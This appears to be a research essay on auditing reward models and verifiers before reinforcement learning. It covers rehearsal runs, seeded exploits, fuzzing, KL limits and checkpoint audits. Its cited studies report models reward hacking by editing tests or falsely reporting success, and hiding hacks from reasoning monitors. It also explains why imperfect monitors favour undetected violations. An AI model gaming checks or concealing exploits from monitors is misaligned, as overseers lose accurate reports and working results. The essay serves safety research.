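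A developer can also rehearse part of the training run. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold only on hard problems, so a rehearsal restricted to hard problems should reveal them sooner. The developer can first measure exposure to find which judges most need a rehearsal, at least for known exploits. Measuring exposure takes little compute. All the audits for the study took about 12 hours on a small graphics processor, while the 36 main training runs took about 175 hours on a larger one.

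A verifier audit and a short pilot may be enough to predict how a policy will hack its reward. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a setting in which they could compute the true reward exactly. They weakened the verifier in seven ways, such as checking only the final outcome or using a language model as the judge, and trained policies against each version. The audit, together with a pilot that measured how often the reward reached its maximum, predicted which form of reward hacking a run would produce. However, the audit compared the verifier with an exact standard, which most developers don't have.

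Rehearsing with a smaller policy is the least trustworthy shortcut. When Raychev and colleagues trained story-writing policies of different sizes, the smaller ones kept improving much longer than the largest.

### When another run finds another exploit

Even with identical settings, the real run may find an exploit that the rehearsal missed. Let $s$ be the chance that some exploit takes hold in a single run. The chance that $n$ independent rehearsals all stay clean is $(1-s)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of $s$ that is still reasonably compatible with the clean rehearsals:

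$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After one clean rehearsal, $s$ could be as high as 95%. Three clean rehearsals lower this bound to 63%, and ten lower it to 26%. One clean rehearsal is therefore weak evidence if the developer knows nothing else.

Results can vary widely between runs. Five of Li and colleagues' ten runs against the same judge collapsed on competition mathematics, so a single rehearsal would have had an even chance of showing no collapse.

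A rehearsal harsher than the real run is less likely to miss an exploit. If the policy has a 20% chance of learning an exploit in the real run, three rehearsals with the same settings would all miss it 51% of the time. If adding steps and removing the KL penalty raise that chance to 60% in each rehearsal, all three would miss it only 6% of the time. Nobody has measured how much those changes raise the chance for a large policy, so a developer can't yet reliably estimate this margin.

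### Making exploits more common at the start

Another way to avoid needing millions of answers is to make the copy more inclined to exploit the reward model before the rehearsal starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can take very little. In its task, a model must combine given numbers into a target number by filling in one file of code, while a second file tests the result. The model can edit both files, so it can solve the problem, change the problem or change the test. The researchers rewarded it for passing the test, and separately checked whether its arithmetic solved the original problem.

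They first trained eight models directly on this reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Fewer than 200 of these solutions, about 1.2%, were cheats.

After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, two of them, with seven and eight billion parameters, learned to cheat within 100 steps, and their cheating rates peaked at 80–90% of attempts. A third model of similar size never learned to cheat. Some smaller models cheated in fewer than 20% of attempts, but a larger share of cheats in the fine-tuning data could raise that rate. One model with three billion parameters eventually cheated about 80% of the time when cheats made up at least 5% of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples.

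Seeding exploits in this way removes much of the policy's advantage in number of attempts. An exploit that would otherwise need millions of answers to appear often enough can become established in a short run. Lyu and colleagues compared three seeded runs with three unseeded ones against the same judge, and exploits became established in all of the seeded runs and none of the unseeded ones. Across their main experiments, an exploit became established in none of 112 cases when it made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning examples, in two of 112 at 1.2%, and in seven of 112 at 4%. This trend is in the expected direction but narrowly missed statistical significance.

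Seeding doesn't help with exploits that nobody knows about, because the red team has to supply examples, and it may even hide those exploits. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a seeded model almost always cheated by changing the test, as the examples had taught it to do, while a model that had learned to cheat without seeding always changed the problem. The two models differed in size, so seeding may not explain the whole contrast. Still, if a red team seeds one exploit and sees it spread, it learns that this exploit is dangerous but learns little about what the unseeded policy would have found.

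The same result is a reason to audit the policy's own training data. Khalifa and colleagues had filtered o4-mini's solutions by keeping those that passed the test, a common practice that also kept solutions that passed by cheating. A developer who trains on another model's solutions may therefore introduce exploits by accident.

### Instructions and access to weights

A red team can also tell the copy to look for exploits. The copy then searches deliberately from the first step, so the red team doesn't have to wait for the policy to find an exploit by chance or learn to reason about its grader.

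Experiments at Meta suggest that such instructions work but aren't essential. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models for 500 steps on hard programming problems with a grader that the models could manipulate. The instructions described three known ways to manipulate it and ranged from asking for these tricks to forbidding them. All four models learned to pass the grader while solving almost none of the problems. Forbidding the tricks delayed and reduced cheating but did not prevent it.

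These instructions named the tricks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model told only to find exploits would discover new ones. The policy therefore keeps its advantage in finding unfamiliar exploits. A copy that follows instructions may also raise false alarms by finding exploits that the real policy would never use.

In a second experiment, the models learned about the grader from invented documents before reinforcement learning, and their instructions didn't mention cheating. They cheated again, but the most common trick varied between models. Two mostly ended the test early with a false report of success, while another mostly changed how the test results were reported. A developer who rehearses with a different model from the one it plans to train could therefore find a different exploit from the one the planned model would use.

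Access to the reward model's weights gives the red team something the policy normally lacks, but it removes none of the policy's own advantages. It is most useful to a red team that also trains an attacker. With the weights, the team can score as many answers as its compute allows. It can also look at the reward model's internal activity for signs of an exploit, as the Auditor of Beigi and colleagues did. The weights also allow a gradient-guided search, but Tiwari and colleagues found this a poor substitute for a policy's search.

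### Fuzzing a verifier

When the reward comes from a program, a red team can use fuzzing, a software-testing technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs to find ones it handles wrongly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to verifiers for arithmetic answers, calls to software tools and short programs. Each verifier came in two versions, one with deliberate but realistic bugs and one with stricter checks. Ray's program altered answers in prescribed ways, such as adding a contradictory result or an unexpected field, and recorded every case that the buggy version accepted and the strict one rejected.

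The buggy verifiers accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of wrong tool calls and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. Adding checks one at a time showed which bugs were most serious. For tool calls, the acceptance rate fell from 87% to 75% when the verifier checked the tool's name, and then to 37% when it also checked the values passed to the tool. Three more checks brought the rate to zero.

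Ray also tested how quickly a search that sees only the reward would find an exploit in a fixed collection of answers. The search needed at most two attempts in 94 of 100 trials for arithmetic and 98 of 100 for tool calls. This is not very surprising, because if a verifier accepts 83% of wrong answers, two wrong answers chosen at random will include an accepted one 97% of the time. The more useful result came from a search that kept altering the highest-scoring answers. Against the buggy arithmetic verifier, its average reward reached 0.97, although only 15% of its answers were right by the strict version. Against the strict version, reward and correctness were both 0.76.

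Tests of open-source checkers show how a failed search can mislead. A checker for tool calls accepted none of 80 wrong answers, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An audit that reported just the acceptance rate would have made it look perfect. A widely used mathematics checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right number somewhere in the text but didn't mark it as the final answer. Another checker rejected these but could read fewer formats.

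Fuzzing runs on an ordinary computer, so for simple verifiers it largely removes the policy's advantage in number of attempts. But people choose which kinds of alteration to test, so the policy can still try others that they didn't think of. Fuzzing also needs a stricter version of the verifier for comparison. A programmer can often write one for arithmetic or tool calls, but usually none exists for a language model that judges essays or proofs.

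### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer who can't make the red team strong enough can restrict the policy instead. With a KL limit, the developer measures the policy's KL divergence from the version the red team audited and stops the run when it reaches a fixed value. This is stricter than a KL penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

A clean random sample and a KL limit together cap how common exploits can become. The sample gives an upper bound on their starting frequency. From that bound and the formula for a change in frequency, we can calculate the loosest KL limit that keeps exploits below a chosen share of the policy's answers. Any other change to the policy uses up some of the limit, leaving less for making exploits more common.

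| Answers in the clean audit | Highest plausible starting frequency | Limit that keeps exploits below 1% | Limit that keeps exploits below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 0.017 nats | 0.40 nats |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.059 nats | 0.83 nats |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 0.082 nats | 1.06 nats |

These limits allow little learning. Under the best-of-n formula, choosing the better of two answers moves the policy by 0.19 nats, and choosing the best of five moves it by 0.81. A much larger audit raises the limits only slightly, because they grow with the logarithm of the audit's size.

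The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that training uses the whole allowance on one exploit, whereas most training also changes the policy in harmless or useful ways. A looser limit may therefore work well in practice, but the calculation would no longer guarantee anything, so the developer would have to justify the limit by experience with similar runs.

### Stopping early

Early stopping limits the number of steps instead. Its weakness as a safety argument is that someone has to know when to stop. For known exploits, Lyu and colleagues predicted a range of steps in which the first exploit would appear, which offers some guidance. Stopping at the start of that range would have been early enough in nine of their ten later runs.

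Stopping at the predicted step would often have been too late. In the six runs with only two seeded exploits, the first exploit to become established did so at 62–73% of the predicted step, because training made it common faster than in the runs used for the forecast. Stopping when the window opens also gives up much of the training. In the example with an exposure of 3.3, the window opened at step 44 of a 300-step run.

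### Auditing at checkpoints

With repeated audits, a developer can train for longer without needing one audit to predict the whole run. The developer trains for a short stretch, audits the policy and the reward model at the checkpoint, and continues if the audit finds nothing wrong. Each audit needs to cover only the exploits the policy could find before the next audit. The red team can also use the latest version of the policy, so its abilities keep pace with the policy's.

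The maximum interval between audits depends on how fast an exploit spreads. Suppose an exploit's frequency doubles every ten training steps. An audit of 4,000 answers could miss an exploit that occurs once in 1,300 answers, which would take about 70 steps to reach 10% of answers. An audit of 300,000 could miss one that occurs once in 100,000, which would take about 130 steps. The second audit is 75 times as large but allows less than twice as much training before the next one, so frequent small audits use reviewers' time better than rare large ones.

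Real exploits won't have a fixed doubling time. In three of the six runs with two seeded exploits, Lyu and colleagues saw a second exploit become established 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. A schedule set for the slowest of these would not catch the other two until they were common.

Repeated audits also give the developer more chances to be wrong. If each of ten audits has an independent 95% chance of covering the next stretch of training, all ten will do so only 60% of the time. But a later audit can catch an exploit that an earlier one missed, because training may have made it common by then, and common exploits are much easier to find. Reviewers who checked a random 250 answers from a batch of 25,000 would have a 92% chance of seeing an exploit that appears in 1% of the batch. If they recognised only one in five instances of it, their chance of catching it would fall to 39%.

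When an audit finds an exploit, the developer can return the policy to the previous checkpoint, repair the reward model and repeat that stretch of training. If the developer does this until reviewers approve the result, the policy that continues to the next stretch keeps nothing it learned from the exploits they found. The repetition makes training slower and more expensive, but no one has to prove in advance that the reward model is sound.

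### Whether the standard is too strict

The conservative-adversary standard may be stricter than necessary if developers can see reward hacking and undo it. Control evaluations use this standard because an AI system that gets past the safeguards even once might cause irreversible harm. When a policy answers a mathematics problem with a lone bracket during training, the developer loses only some computing time and perhaps a training run.

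Alignment researchers call a situation low-stakes if no small number of an AI system's decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour over a long period is then important, and developers can keep correcting it with new data. One way to make this precise is to compare the system with a well-aligned one that makes the same decisions. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total loss to the order of

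$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose each decision can lose at most one unit, retraining takes 1,000 decisions and the system makes ten billion decisions. Ignoring constant factors, the total loss is 100 million units, or 0.01 per decision. The average loss shrinks as the number of decisions, $T$, grows, because the system makes most of its mistakes before developers correct them. Mathematicians have proved guarantees of this form for simple learning problems but not for neural networks. Experience with neural networks nevertheless seems broadly consistent with them.

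On this view, a reward model only has to reward the right answers among those the policy currently writes, rather than withstand every possible attack. Developers can update it as the policy changes. They deploy the finished policy, not the reward model, so exploits that the policy never learned, or that developers trained away, don't matter to users. Crude reward hacking also makes a product worse and appears even in weak models, so companies have a commercial reason to deal with it early.

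This argument is strong for a policy that only writes text during training and cannot act on the world. It is weaker for an agent with access to real systems, because a single decision in training might matter. It also fails if the developer keeps using the reward model after training, for example to filter the deployed policy's answers, because answers that exploit the filter could reach users.

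Even for a policy that only writes text, the argument depends on reviewers noticing reward hacking, which is hard when the exploits are persuasive wrong answers. The supply of fresh human judgements is also limited. A policy meant to do things that no person in its training data could do may need far more training than people can supervise, and the reward model would then have to work for longer without correction.

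### What reward hacking can leave behind

The low-stakes argument also assumes that a policy which stops exploiting the reward model is as good as one that never did. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model which learns reward hacking on training tasks can become misaligned in other ways too. According to Hu and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers also saw misaligned reasoning paired with final responses that looked safe. A developer who repaired the reward model and kept training the same policy might therefore remove the cheating that people had noticed but leave other changes in place.

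Other experiments support part of this. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained to cheat on number puzzles also cheated on standard programming benchmarks outside their training. The cheating spread only from one kind of code to another, so this gives little evidence about broader misconduct. But it does mean a developer can't confine the damage to the task with the faulty reward.

Reward hacking can also spread from one model to others. Hu and colleagues gave several untrained agents ten example programs, written by a model that had learned to cheat, to use in writing their own. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 used the same cheat in 85% of its programs and the later Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used it in fewer than 1%. Retraining the first model would not fix programs it had already passed on. Having a model review the code reduced cheating, although some reviewers also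 rejected genuine solutions.

These findings are a reason to prefer reverting to a clean checkpoint over training a bad habit away. Reverting removes everything the policy learned after that checkpoint, including changes nobody has noticed. It works only if the checkpoint is clean, which depends on the audits done up to that point.

Training against verifiers doesn't always leave a model with a lasting tendency to follow the grader's preferences, however. In December 2026, a researcher writing as vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method of Højmark and colleagues on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The study did not find the growth in this tendency that Højmark and colleagues had found in OpenAI's o3. This single failed replication on a different model suggests that the effect depends on the model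 or on how its developers trained it, but it doesn't refute the original result.

### When the monitor joins the reward

A developer who penalises reward hacking can make it harder to see. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

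Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common over the run. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the silent ones increased from 11 to 46. Someone watching only for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although both runs were small and neither was part of a released model.

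Models can also hide their exploits without any such penalty. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues where the instructions didn't mention cheating, two of the four models hid or disguised nearly all their hacks in their written reasoning, and the other two did so about 30% of the time.

Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that this kind of result follows from the incentives. In the analysis, an agent earns reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still earns more reward on average, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

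Suppose, for example, that honest work earns an average reward of 0.4, a violation earns 1, and the monitor subtracts 2 when it detects a violation. If $m$ is the chance of detection, a violation earns $1 - 2m$ on average, which is more than honest work earns whenever $m$ is below 30%. A monitor that catches half of all violations reduces their average reward to zero. But if it catches only 10% of one particular kind, that kind earns 0.8 on average, and training will reinforce it like any other exploit in the reward.

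Baum concludes that improving the monitor helps but leads to a contest in which even one loss may be unacceptable to developers. This is an argument about what training favours, and a real policy may never find the blind spot. The argument does have some experimental support. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) used a language model to rate how genuine other models' reasoning was during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the models being trained produced more reasoning that justified breaking the principles they were supposed to follow.

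A developer can avoid this by keeping the audit's verdicts out of the reward and using them only to decide whether to keep a run. That still selects for exploits the audit misses, but much less strongly. Suppose half of all runs lead to reward hacking and the audit catches 80% of those. If the developer repeats the run until one passes, the chance that the accepted policy is hacking is 17% (0.1 divided by 0.6), no matter how many runs it took. Training on the audit's verdicts has no such limit, because each step can move the policy further towards exploits the audit misses. Repairing the reward model after each failed audit falls in between, since the repairs remove the exploits the audit detects and leave the others.
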